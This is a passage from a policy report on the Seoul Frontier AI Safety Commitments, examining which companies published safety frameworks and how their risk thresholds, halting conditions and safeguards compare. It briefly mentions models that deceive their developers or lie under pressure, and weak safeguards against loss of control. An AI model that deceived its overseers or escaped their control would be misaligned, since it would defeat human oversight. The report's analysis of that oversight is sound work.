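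The reviewers used the government's advice as their standard, but others thought that standard was too low. MIRI's *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023) judged most of the government's requests to be fine, but found some things "glaringly missing", such as independent risk assessments. It judged none of the companies' policies to be close to adequate. MIRI is a research institute that has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction, so it held the companies to a high standard.

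### Where the Seoul text came from

The Commitments resemble the British paper so closely that whoever drafted them almost certainly consulted it. The two definitions of frontier AI are nearly identical, except that the Commitments replace "today's most advanced models" with "the most advanced models". Both documents also use the phrase "how, if at all". The British paper has it in brackets, in a list of details that companies might share about the role of third parties, while the Commitments use it in paragraph VIII, where it is the paragraph's weak point.

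| Seoul paragraph | Closest earlier source | What changed in Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks | British paper: assess before development and deployment, and later "as appropriate" | "As appropriate" now applies to assessment before and during training |
| II. Set thresholds | British paper: consult governments and others; OpenAI: explain each threshold | Advice from home governments became optional, and companies should give examples |
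| III. Explain mitigations | British paper and Anthropic: name the measures for each threshold in advance | Companies need only explain how they will choose them |
| IV. Act on a threshold | British paper: reassess the remaining risk and prepare to pause; Anthropic and OpenAI: stop without adequate protections | All signatories promise not to develop or deploy in extreme cases |
| V. Keep improving | British paper: refine thresholds and support research on testing | Little |
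| VI. Assign responsibility | British paper: internal accountability with external verification | External verification disappeared |
| VII. Report publicly | British paper: update governments and other companies, and consider publishing summaries | Public reporting became the rule, with exceptions |
| VIII. Explain outsiders' role | British paper: one item in a list of details to share | It became a separate promise |

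The governments' clearest additions were a deadline for adopting a scaling policy, which the British paper had not set, and a longer list of companies. The promise to stop was also firmer than the British advice, which had only recommended preparing to pause. Anthropic and OpenAI had already accepted a similar commitment, but most other signatories had not.

Some other apparent additions had precedents. The British paper had already suggested consulting governments on thresholds. OpenAI had given a reason for each of its risk levels and two examples of how it would respond to a rising risk, five months before the Commitments called for explanations and examples. That does not prove the drafters copied OpenAI, since asking someone to explain a threshold is not an unusual idea.

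Giving the role to *home* governments was a bigger change. The British paper defined "relevant government authorities" as any national or international body with a suitable mandate to receive information from AI companies. UK AISI could have been a relevant authority for an American company. The Commitments mention only home governments by name, so Britain would have to rely on companies counting it among their other "trusted actors".

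The Commitments also left out some of the paper's most useful advice. The government had recommended that companies inform the authorities when a model met a threshold, and again before deployment once they had assessed the remaining risk. The Commitments require neither. The paper had recommended setting thresholds deliberately low, so that a company would have time to act before a model became dangerous. Anthropic did this with its sixfold margin, but under the Commitments companies need only monitor how close a model is to a threshold.

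The British paper helps clarify whether using a model inside the company counts as deploying it under the Commitments. Officials gave internal use as an example of small-scale deployment and advised that security measures might need to be in place before it began. That supports the broad reading of "deploy", but the drafters did not include the example in the Commitments, and a company could cite the omission to argue for a narrower reading.

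The mixture of sources also helps explain why paragraph IV is awkward to apply. The British government wrote mainly about levels of *risk*, while the companies defined their levels mainly by what a model could do. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, an American think tank's comparison of the British guidance with company policy, shows how a company might convert between the two. It tentatively suggests tying ASL-4 to a yearly risk, measured before mitigation, of up to one in ten thousand, and ASL-3 to a risk of up to one in a million. Nobody could measure such risks precisely, but companies using the same figures would at least have had a common threshold.

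### Who drafted it?

No British or South Korean official appears to have said publicly who drafted the Commitments. Neither government seems to have published earlier versions or said which companies asked for changes. Their statements on the day described the companies' role differently and are of little help.

The similarities in wording suggest that British officials probably wrote an early draft, but anyone could have borrowed from a public document. The weaker clauses could as easily have come from officials trying to attract companies that had never published a safety framework as from company lawyers. Even if officials wrote every word, many of the ideas had come from METR and the companies, partly through the British paper.

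### The position on signing day

By 21 May 2024, three of the original sixteen companies had published the kind of detailed policy they were all promising. They were Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to METR's August 2024 comparison. The other thirteen had until February 2025 to publish a first version. Meta, for example, was already testing its models for some cyber and weapons risks, but had not published a framework that tied the results to a decision.

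The three companies were closest to meeting the first four paragraphs. Each had described when it would test its models and which abilities would concern it. Anthropic had gone furthest in turning its thresholds into tests and had listed the protections an ASL-3 model would need. OpenAI had firm rules about when to stop but had not settled which test results would put a model at each risk level. Google DeepMind had defined its levels in words but had not yet turned them into tests.

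The three companies were less far along on transparency. OpenAI had released a new model, GPT-4o, the week before the summit and said that it had evaluated the model under its framework and found no more than medium risk. It had not published the scorecard that the framework called for, so outsiders could not check the rating. It had also promised independent audits of the scorecard, at intervals that its own advisory group would set. Anthropic had promised to publish its test results "where possible", and Google DeepMind had made no general promise to publish its own. No company had yet explained, as called for in paragraph VIII, how outsiders help to assess its models, its framework and whether it follows that framework.

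## How many signatories published a framework by the Paris summit?

According to METR's early 2025 index, ten of the original sixteen signatories had published a safety framework by 10 February 2025, the day the Paris summit opened. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. Magic, which joined later, had also published one, bringing the total to eleven of twenty.

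Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had published frameworks before the Seoul announcement. That left thirteen original signatories to meet the deadline, and seven did, though one of them, xAI, published only a draft. METR left out documents from IBM and Samsung that a more generous count would include.

### The twenty signatories

| Company | Document | First published | On 10 February 2025 | In December 2025 |
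|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original sixteen** | | | | |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | About 9 February 2025 | Published | Published |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 19 September 2023 | Published | Published (version 2.2) |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | Published | Published |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Probably early February 2025 | Published | Published |
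| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | 17 May 2024 | Published | Published (version 3.0) |
| IBM | AI Safety and Governance Framework | 7 February 2025 | Summary of existing practices | No change known |
| Inflection AI | None | | Nothing | Nothing |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Early February 2025 | Published | Published |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Probably early February 2025 | Published | Published |
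| Mistral AI | None | | Nothing | Nothing |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | Between the Seoul and Paris summits | Published | Published |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 18 December 2023 | Published | Published (version 2) |
| Samsung Electronics | AI Safety Framework | February 2025 | On-device AI only | No change known |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None | | Nothing | Nothing |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Probably 10 February 2025 | Draft | Published |
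| Zhipu.ai | None | | Nothing | Nothing |
| **Later additions** | | | | |
| 01.AI | None | | Nothing | Nothing |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | By early July 2024 | Published | Published |
| MiniMax | None | | Nothing | Nothing |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 | Nothing | Published |

Some of these dates are estimates because not every company dated its document. Amazon's file name ends in "2-7-final-2-9", which suggests that staff finished the framework between 7 and 9 February, just before the summit. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of an Amazon model under the framework and refers to commitments the company made at the Paris summit. This fits publication in the last few days before the summit or on its first day. Cohere's file name gives only the month.

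METR seems to have listed the frameworks in order of publication. Its order matches the dates available from other sources, so it is a reasonable guide to the rest. G42 comes between Meta and Cohere, which both published in February, and Microsoft comes between Cohere and Amazon. If the order is right, six of the seven companies that met the deadline did so in roughly the last ten days.

It is harder to tell when Naver, the seventh, published its framework. METR lists Naver after Magic, a start-up that builds AI for writing code. Magic had published its policy by early July 2024, when Import AI (2024), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, described it as another responsible scaling policy. That was about seven months before the British government listed Magic as a signatory.

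### The xAI draft

Two copies of xAI's draft are in circulation. One has 10 February 2025 in its file name, which would put it on the deadline, and the other has 20 February. METR linked to the later copy in its March 2025 review of the frameworks, so readers following that link could conclude that xAI was ten days late.

The earlier date, 10 February, is probably right. Both copies open with the same text, in which xAI (2025) promised an updated version within three months. In *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, Çelebi (2025) reported in May that xAI had missed its 10 May deadline for the update, which was exactly three months after 10 February.

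The draft's content is a bigger problem than its date. xAI expected the draft to apply only to "future models not currently in development", so it covered no version of xAI's Grok model that was already in use or in development. Publishing was meant to demonstrate responsible development, which a policy for models that did not yet exist could not do.

xAI also left its thresholds blank. It listed tests that it might use to measure dangerous knowledge, but wrote "X%" for each limit, followed by an example. For a test of practical virology, the example was 15%. xAI noted that expert virologists averaged 22.1% on that test and that the best AI models had scored 35.4%. It intended to choose the tests and set the real limits in a future version. Its plans for preventing loss of control of a model were, by its own account, not fully developed.

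OpenAI's first framework had also contained "X%", but only as a placeholder for test results. It described its risk levels in words, whereas xAI had left out the limits themselves.

A draft can satisfy the promise to publish, since the Commitments do not require a final version. It is much harder to argue that xAI's draft satisfied paragraph II, which requires companies to set thresholds. xAI eventually published a version without the word "draft", marked as last updated on 20 August 2025, more than three months after the company's own deadline.

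### IBM and Samsung

IBM published *Trustworthy AI at scale* (2025) on 7 February, three days before the summit. In this post, the company described its AI governance framework in more detail and said its approach aligned with the "core objectives" of the Commitments. IBM evidently considered the post a response to Seoul, but METR did not count it as a framework.

Samsung's *AI Safety Framework* is a five-page document about *on-device AI*, meaning AI that runs on a product such as a phone rather than in a data centre. Samsung was concerned with privacy, reliability and malicious attacks, and built the framework around fairness, transparency and accountability. These concerns are sensible for a maker of consumer electronics but very different from the risk of biological weapons.

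Samsung may not have meant the document as its response to the Commitments. The company says in *AI Ethics*, an account of its work on the subject, that it joined a separate pledge, the Seoul AI Business Pledge, in May 2024 and fulfilled it in February 2025, partly by announcing its safety framework.

The wording of the Commitments supports METR's decision to leave out IBM and Samsung. The text on AGORA requires "a safety framework focused on severe risks", and neither company's document had that focus. The companies could reply that they had no frontier models, but a page explaining how they would recognise one would then have been a better answer than a general account of AI governance.

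METR was not a detached observer. It had promoted the idea of these frameworks, and Amazon thanked it for feedback on a draft, so its idea of what counts as a framework had influenced some of the documents it was counting. It also warned that listing a document was no endorsement of the contents. Other rules give other totals:

| What counts on 10 February 2025 | Original sixteen | All twenty |
|---|---|---|
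| METR's list, without xAI's draft | 9 | 10 |
| METR's list | 10 | 11 |
| METR's list, plus IBM and Samsung | 12 | 13 |

A stricter count could also exclude frameworks without capability thresholds. In its March review, METR found none in the frameworks from Naver and Cohere, which would reduce its count from ten to eight. It credited xAI with thresholds, although the numbers were still placeholders.

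### The companies that published nothing

Of the original sixteen signatories, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai had published no framework that METR could find almost nine months after signing.

Seven of the nine American companies on the original list met the Paris summit deadline, compared with three of the seven from elsewhere. Mistral's failure to publish was awkward for France, which hosted the summit and had no other company on the list. Only one of the two companies from the United Arab Emirates, G42, published a framework. These numbers are too small to support much of a conclusion about any one country, but the Commitments' geographical reach, which Sunak had praised in Seoul, was narrower among the companies that met the deadline than among the original signatories.

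Judging the four later signatories by the same date would be unfair, because the public learned their names from MLex only three days before the summit, though they may have agreed to join some time earlier. Magic had a policy ready, while 01.AI, MiniMax and NVIDIA did not.

### Ten published and ten fell short

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, gave a less positive assessment of the original sixteen signatories. It launched its Seoul Commitment Tracker as the Paris summit opened and announced the findings on 19 February. It graded each company's written policy and also considered the company's actions where there was evidence of them. Anthropic received the best grade, a B-, and six companies received an F.

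The tracker's creator advised readers not to take the grades too seriously. Each grade combines many judgements about quality, which another reviewer could easily weigh differently. A second finding, that ten of the sixteen companies had "failed to publicly fulfill every component" of the promise, is easier to compare with METR's list.

The Midas Project must have used that phrase to mean that each of the ten companies had missed at least one component. The phrase could also mean that they had fulfilled nothing, but Meta and xAI were among the ten, and both had published a document.

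This is compatible with METR's finding that ten companies had published a framework. The six that METR counted as having none necessarily fell short, because publishing one was part of the promise. That leaves four companies that published a framework but missed something else. Two of them were Meta and xAI, and The Midas Project did not name the others in its announcement. The remaining six published and covered every component.

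| | Covered every component | Missed at least one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Did not publish a framework | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 6 | 10 | 16 |

This arithmetic is correct only if The Midas Project agreed with METR about IBM and Samsung. If it accepted either document as a framework, fewer companies failed to publish and more published something incomplete. The Midas Project gave six F grades, and METR's list has six companies without a framework, but the announcement did not list the grades, so these may not be the same six companies.

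The companies that covered every component still did not get high marks. The Midas Project found that risk thresholds were vague across the industry, including at OpenAI and Microsoft. It rated the choice of risks more favorably because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had addressed biological weapons, cyber attacks and models that deceive their developers.

The group's executive director, Tyler Johnston, called the Commitments "an extraordinary step forward" and wanted the companies to follow through. Jimmy Pham, who managed the programme, worried that companies would gain a good reputation from making safety promises without keeping them. He thought governments and civil society had to prevent that.

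### Where "12 of 16" comes from

Some accounts of the Commitments give a higher figure. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, has both the number and the date wrong when it reports a 75% compliance rate, with 12 of the 16 companies having published frameworks by December 2024.

The number probably comes from METR's March 2025 review. METR wrote that sixteen companies had agreed to the Commitments, four more had joined since, and twelve had published policies. Dividing twelve by sixteen overlooks the four later companies, two of which, Magic and NVIDIA, are among the twelve. The correct figures for March 2025 are ten of the original sixteen (63%) and twelve of all twenty (60%).

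The date makes the error worse, because at the end of December 2024 no more than four of the original sixteen signatories had a framework: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and possibly Naver. Amazon, Cohere and xAI did not publish theirs until February 2025, and G42, Meta and Microsoft apparently didn't either.

Adding IBM and Samsung to METR's ten would give an honest count of twelve of the sixteen signatories, though they would be a different twelve companies. This count would require accepting Samsung's document on consumer electronics as a framework for severe risks, and it would be true only from February 2025.

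### Publication after the deadline

NVIDIA was probably the first signatory to publish late, in the weeks after the summit. METR's early index, which already included xAI's draft, listed NVIDIA among the companies without a framework, but the March review included its Frontier AI Risk Assessment. METR may have overlooked the document earlier. Either way, NVIDIA published less than two months after it was publicly listed as a signatory, while several original signatories had still not published after nine months.

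A later version of METR's index still listed six signatories without a published framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. When METR updated its review in December 2025, it still counted twelve companies with frameworks. NVIDIA was thus the only signatory to publish a first framework between the Paris summit and the end of that year. None of the original sixteen signatories that missed the deadline published one later in the year, at least by METR's standard. The commitment seems to have had little effect on them after the deadline passed.

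It is uncertain whether any of the six published a framework in 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades leading AI companies, ranked Mistral last in July 2026 and gave it a failing grade. This does not prove that Mistral still had no framework, because xAI also failed and had published one.

A first framework from 2026 would also be weaker evidence that a company was keeping its Seoul promise, since the law had begun to require similar documents. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework on their websites and comply with it. Companies can also sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they are following the AI Act, which commits them to defining measurable levels of risk. A small developer might fall outside the Californian law, so its new framework could still be a late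 attempt to meet the Seoul commitment. If a large developer published one, it would be difficult to tell whether the pledge or the law had prompted it.

Companies that had already published a framework kept revising it. METR's *Published company policies* includes nine versions of Anthropic's policy, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4. Version 2.0, from October 2024, was in force at the Paris summit, and Anthropic has revised the policy seven times since. A count from February 2025 shows which companies had published by the deadline, but many of the rules in those documents may no longer apply.

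## Do the published frameworks set thresholds of intolerable risk?

Most of the published frameworks contain capability thresholds, the points at which a model needs stronger safeguards. None fully states how much risk the company would still accept once those safeguards are in place. Companies therefore usually rely on their own judgement when they compare residual risk with a threshold, as paragraph IV calls for. Some companies also made their safeguards depend on cost or on what their competitors do.

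### What the twelve frameworks contain

In December 2025, METR compared the twelve frameworks that signatories had published by then. Five of the elements it looked for bear on paragraphs II to IV:

| Element | Frameworks with it | Companies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
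| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Safeguards for deployed models | 12 | None |

Six of the original sixteen signatories had thresholds and both kinds of halting condition: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. More than eighteen months after signing, the other ten had either no framework that METR recognised or one that lacked at least one of these elements.

Amazon promises not to deploy a model that crosses its thresholds without adequate safeguards, but METR found no matching promise about development. Paragraph IV of the Commitments covers both deployment and development, so Amazon could follow its own framework while continuing to train a model that the Commitments would require it to stop training.

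METR recorded whether an element was present, and a few words could be enough. It counted NVIDIA as having conditions for halting development because NVIDIA mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary", though NVIDIA doesn't say when a pause would be necessary. It counted Google DeepMind because the company gives examples of when it would find a risk acceptable for further development, which implies that it would otherwise stop. Microsoft says much more plainly that it "will pause development and deployment" if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. Magic could arguably have counted under deployment as well, since it requires mitigations before wide release of any model that triggers its dangerous-capability tests.

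### Triggers and limits

A capability threshold usually works as a trigger. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, describes thresholds as a way to determine when a model needs more tests or safeguards and when its developer should pause. Companies expect to cross some of these thresholds. OpenAI, for example, will release a model that has reached its "High" threshold once the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks.

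An intolerable-risk threshold is a limit that a company should never exceed. The UK government seems to have understood thresholds this way in May 2024, when it announced that the frameworks would explain what companies would do "to ensure thresholds are not surpassed".

A company that sets its threshold by capability also needs a standard for deciding when its safeguards are adequate. OpenAI's "sufficiently" and Google DeepMind's promise to reduce the likelihood of severe harm to "an acceptable level" are both vague standards. Google DeepMind's later *Frontier Safety Framework 3.1* describes the company's capability levels as only "one important component" of deciding whether it can accept a risk.

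Microsoft comes closer to setting a second standard. It rates models from low to critical and applies safeguards to keep each model at medium or below. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, medium means that the model gives someone who already has PhD-level expertise some help with a known threat. A tester could check whether the protected model still helps people with less training. Meta promises to reduce high risks to "moderate levels", but Stelling and colleagues found no definition of "moderate".

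### Four treatments of biological weapons

Most of the twelve frameworks cover biological weapons, which makes them a convenient test case. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reported an emerging industry consensus on a core threshold, but the companies word their thresholds quite differently, and some wordings are much easier to check than others. The footnote preserved on AGORA does not specify who should be able to assess a breach. The table below indicates whether someone outside the company could do so.

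| Company | What crosses the threshold | Could an outsider tell? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats | Partly. A trial could measure the help, but no result counts as "meaningful" in advance |
| Meta | A model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, such as low-skilled groups carrying out complex laboratory work | Hardly. The answer depends on other models and on Meta's view of the remaining obstacles |
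| G42 | "Enabling an individual with only introductory biology experience in developing a biological weapon" | Partly. Public benchmarks can rule some models out |
| Cohere | No threshold | There is nothing to cross |

**OpenAI** defines the novices as anyone with a basic relevant technical background and compares the model with the tools available in 2021. This is nearly an experimental design, in which a tester would compare how far one group got with the model and another with 2021 tools. Because the date is fixed, the threshold does not rise when a competitor releases a more helpful model.

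The size of the difference is hard to judge. No responsible tester would let the groups make a weapon, so the groups would have to work on safer stand-in tasks, and OpenAI does not say how large an improvement on those tasks would be meaningful. Outsiders can also usually test only the released model, which refuses dangerous requests, while OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses. OpenAI regards any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. An outsider with alarming results could therefore make a good case that the model had crossed the threshold, but could not rule that out with reassuring results.

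Google DeepMind's threshold is harder to test from outside. A model reaches the threshold if it gives people with low to medium resources an advantage in "reference scenarios" that results in additional expected harm "at severe scale". A tester would need to know which scenarios the company uses and how much harm it considers severe.

In *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), **Meta** first identifies catastrophic outcomes and then asks whether advances in technology make them possible. It breaks each outcome into unusually concrete threat scenarios. In one, small groups of people with low or moderate skill can "consistently execute relevant and complex wet-lab biological protocols".

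The problem is Meta's rule for stopping, whose thresholds depend on how far a model would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios. In a critique titled *Meta's Frontier AI Framework*, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, asks whether a model still counts if another model, or a small group of human experts, could provide the same help. Suppose Alder, the imaginary company from the earlier example, releases a model that can guide a novice through making a weapon. If Birch then builds an equally capable model, Birch could argue that its model does not uniquely enable anything. The Center for AI Policy also objects that a model must have all the capabilities a threat requires to reach the threshold, so a model that solved only the hardest step could stay below it.

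Some of this criticism leaves out Meta's lower tier. A model that gives "significant uplift" towards a scenario without enabling it counts as high risk, and Meta will not release it until mitigations reduce the risk. The word "uniquely" applies to the critical threshold, at which Meta would stop development. An outsider would still have to survey every other available model to know whether Meta's had crossed that threshold. Meta has since replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute to", which removes most of this problem.

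**G42** identifies the person its threshold is about but does not say how much help counts as "enabling" or what to compare it with. If a G42 model scores lower on relevant public benchmarks than another company's model that is "definitively below the capability threshold", G42 presumes that its own model is below it too. Outsiders could compare the scores, but they would have to trust whoever decided that the other company's model was below the threshold.

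**Cohere** is mainly concerned with other dangers. Cohere (2025) describes managing AI risk as protecting models and business systems from unauthorised access and disruption, and ensuring that its products do not harm people or society. METR lists malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code among the risks Cohere covers. According to Stelling and colleagues, Cohere explicitly excluded radiological and nuclear risks, and models that act or replicate autonomously, because it considered the research too immature. Cohere at least considered these risks and gave a reason for excluding them, which most companies did not do for the risks they left out. But paragraph II still commits it to setting a threshold, even if the research is immature.

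A numerical threshold can still be hard to check. Under the framework it published in August 2025, xAI will deploy a model only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because the questions are in an internal benchmark. The test also measures how reliably the model refuses, which gives little indication of how dangerous its answers would be. xAI's threshold for honesty is easier to check because it uses a named benchmark, MASK, which tests whether a model lies under pressure, but a model can lie in just under half of the tests and still pass.

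### The SaferAI study

Stelling and colleagues scored every framework, which METR had not attempted. They based their 65 criteria on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted parts. *Risk identification* covers which dangers a company looks for. *Risk analysis and evaluation* is the closest to paragraph II, because it covers how much risk the company accepts and which measurements would show that a model exceeds that level. *Risk treatment* covers safeguards, and *risk governance* covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

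The researchers scored each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (an exemplary account), with five steps in between. They scored firm wording such as "we will" higher than "we may consider". Within each part, they gave more weight to the criteria they thought mattered more. One researcher did the initial scoring for the governance criteria and another did the rest. Two others then reviewed all 780 scores for consistency.

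| Company | Analysis and evaluation | Identification | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 21% | 26% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 28% | 32% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 18% | 17% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 27% | 23% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 21% | 22% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Amazon | 16% | 11% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| Microsoft | 13% | 7% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
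| NVIDIA | 11% | 14% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| xAI | 21% | 22% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| Magic | 14% | 12% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 5% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| **Median** | 17% | 16% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| **Best of all combined** | 39% | 47% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row describes an imaginary framework that combines the best answer any company gave on each criterion. It would score 54%, three times the median. Companies can't easily blame every low score on impossible demands, because on many criteria a competitor had already published something better. Some of these better answers came from smaller developers. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company other than Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI or xAI. G42, for instance, scored 90% for having a management committee dedicated to AI risk, while no other company scored above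 25%. The researchers suggest that smaller developers sometimes scored higher partly because ambitious promises are easier to publish if a company is unlikely to have to act on them soon.

The researchers scored companies against an aspirational standard from industries that have managed dangerous technology for decades, so Anthropic's 34% does not mean that it kept about a third of its Seoul promises. Several criteria, such as having an executive risk officer, are not in the Commitments. The scores also measure what companies wrote, which may be better or worse than what they do. A company could score well for defining a threshold that is far too high to catch a dangerous model. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Meta's thresholds for cyber attacks seem very high.

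SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. It disclosed this and published its reasoning for every score, so readers can check for favouritism, but G42's position still deserves some caution. Other assessors have ranked the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which looks at safety practices more widely, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead. The top two companies lead the bottom three by enough that considerable disagreement about individual scores wouldn't change that, but it probably could change the order in the middle of the table.

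### How much risk would a company accept?

A *risk tolerance* is the maximum risk a company will accept. Stelling and colleagues wanted companies to express it as a combination of a harm's severity and likelihood. Alder, for example, might accept no more than a one-in-a-million chance each year that its model contributes to an attack that kills a thousand people. This limit would be a threshold of intolerable risk in the most literal sense.

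All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and the other nine scored below 10%.

The companies did much better at describing harm than at stating what probability of it they would tolerate. Meta scored 75% for describing the outcomes it wants to prevent. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI sets its level lower, at more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. Neither OpenAI nor xAI gives a probability, so either could accept a one-in-ten chance of disaster, or refuse a one-in-a-billion chance, without contradicting its framework.

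Paragraph II recommends that companies seek outside guidance about how much risk to accept, but almost every company scored zero on this. Google DeepMind got 10% for mentioning relevant research and information from industry forums.

The usual defence is that the science is too young. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an account of discussions around the Paris summit, reports that participants found it hard to translate between risk thresholds and capability thresholds, and that uncertainty about how to model the risks had led companies to adopt different approaches. Microsoft similarly says that describing its capability thresholds in words offers "important flexibility" while understanding of the risks is still developing.

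The SaferAI scores partly support this defence. Combining every company's best answers would give a score of 75% for governance but only 39% for risk analysis and evaluation. Banking and aviation have long used boards, auditors and risk officers, and AI companies could copy them. There may not yet be a good method to copy for estimating the chance that a chatbot contributes to a biological attack.

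But the defence is better at explaining why companies can't measure a risk than why they don't say how much of it they would accept, which is mostly a question of values. In 2023, when the science was even younger, the think tank IAPS had already suggested yearly limits as low as one in a million. A company might reply that a limit it can't measure would give false reassurance and perhaps create legal liability. That is a reasonable objection to relying on the number alone, but a stated limit would still let outsiders check the company's reasoning against it and see if the company later decided to accept more risk.

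### When safeguards fall short

The frameworks contain more detail on mitigations, the subject of paragraph III. Amazon scored 74% on protecting its models from theft, helped by nearly three pages on measures such as encryption. Safeguards against misuse were less developed, with a top score of 40% shared by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Safeguards against a model that humans can no longer control were the weakest. Their median score was 6%, and companies mostly described research they hoped would produce such safeguards.

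Listing safeguards is also easier than showing that they are strong enough. Stelling and colleagues found no company that demonstrated in advance that its security or misuse safeguards would meet its own standards. They also report that no company set a measurable limit for its misuse safeguards, such as a maximum rate at which attackers get past them. xAI's limit of 1 in 20 answers seems to contradict this, unless Stelling and colleagues counted it as a measure of the model's risk rather than of its safeguards.

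The frameworks vary in how strongly they state paragraph IV's promise to stop. OpenAI makes one of the clearest commitments, saying it will "halt further development" of any model that reaches the "Critical" level until it has specified adequate safeguards. It had not specified any when it wrote the rule, so reaching that level would lead directly to a halt. Below that level, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks", and has a great deal of freedom because the framework states no limit on residual risk.

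Meta promises to pause development while it investigates a model that seems to have crossed its critical threshold. It then looks for other barriers that would prevent the catastrophe, such as a practical step the model cannot help with. If it finds one, it adds new threat scenarios to its framework and assesses the model again. This could be sensible, because a capability matters less if another barrier still prevents the catastrophe. It also lets Meta revise the scenarios after seeing the results, although paragraph IV refers to "pre-defined thresholds".

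SaferAI and METR disagree about which companies have firmly promised to halt development. Stelling and colleagues gave their highest score for a halting policy, 50%, to Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. xAI had written only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", and METR did not list it among the companies with conditions for halting development. Microsoft scored no more than 25%, despite its plain sentence about pausing. When specialists disagree after reading the same documents, a member of the public has little chance of holding a company to such a promise.

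### Conditions about cost and competitors

Two frameworks from February 2025 contain conditions that could weaken a safeguard even after a model has crossed a threshold. Under Meta's framework, the company will limit access to a critical-level model to a small number of experts and protect the model from theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". This condition applies to the security measures, not to Meta's promise to stop developing such a model.

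This security still matters, because a model too dangerous to finish would also be dangerous if stolen. The qualification "technically feasible" is reasonable, since no company can guarantee that it will keep out a determined state. But "commercially practicable" also lets Meta reject an effective measure because it costs too much. The less dangerous "high" level has no such qualification.

In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of the protocols described there might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because some protections do little for society unless every relevant company has them. In Version 3.0 of the framework, it applies the same reasoning to security for a model that can automate AI research. Google DeepMind recommends a high level of protection, but says this "must be taken on by the frontier AI field as a whole".

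The argument is strongest for theft. Google DeepMind's February text lists, as one danger, that people could misuse a model to speed up AI research and build other powerful models unsafely. If several companies have such a model, a thief will go to the one with the weakest security. Google would then have paid for protection, and perhaps slowed its own research, without preventing much. The Frontier Model Forum makes a related point, cited by Stelling and colleagues, that fixed thresholds could disadvantage careful companies if their competitors keep weaker safeguards.

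Other frameworks contain similar conditions. In the version of its framework that SaferAI scored, Anthropic wrote that it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer had reached the same dangerous capability without equivalent protection. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. Stelling and colleagues found a comparable clause in OpenAI's framework. They object that each company's standard now depends on the others', so if one company lowers its safeguards, the others have grounds to follow.

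Small increases can also add up. Suppose ten companies release models one after another, and each release raises the risk of an attack by 5% over its previous level. Every company can truthfully describe its contribution as small, but by the end the risk is about 63% higher. Companies would detect this increase if they measured total risk against a fixed limit, but not if they compared each model only with the latest competitor's.

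The defence is also weakest for the first company to reach a dangerous capability. That company cannot point to a competitor with the same capability, and its safeguards protect the public without relying on anyone else's. Meta's "uniquely" criterion does cover this case, because the first model to enable a threat scenario would plainly count. But once one company has released such a model, every later developer can treat the damage as already done.

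Unlike the policies METR proposed in 2023, the Commitments contain no exception based on competitors' actions. A company could try to argue that the footnote on thresholds permits one, because it allows a threshold to reflect "other relevant risk factors".

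## Did the companies keep their promises after publishing?

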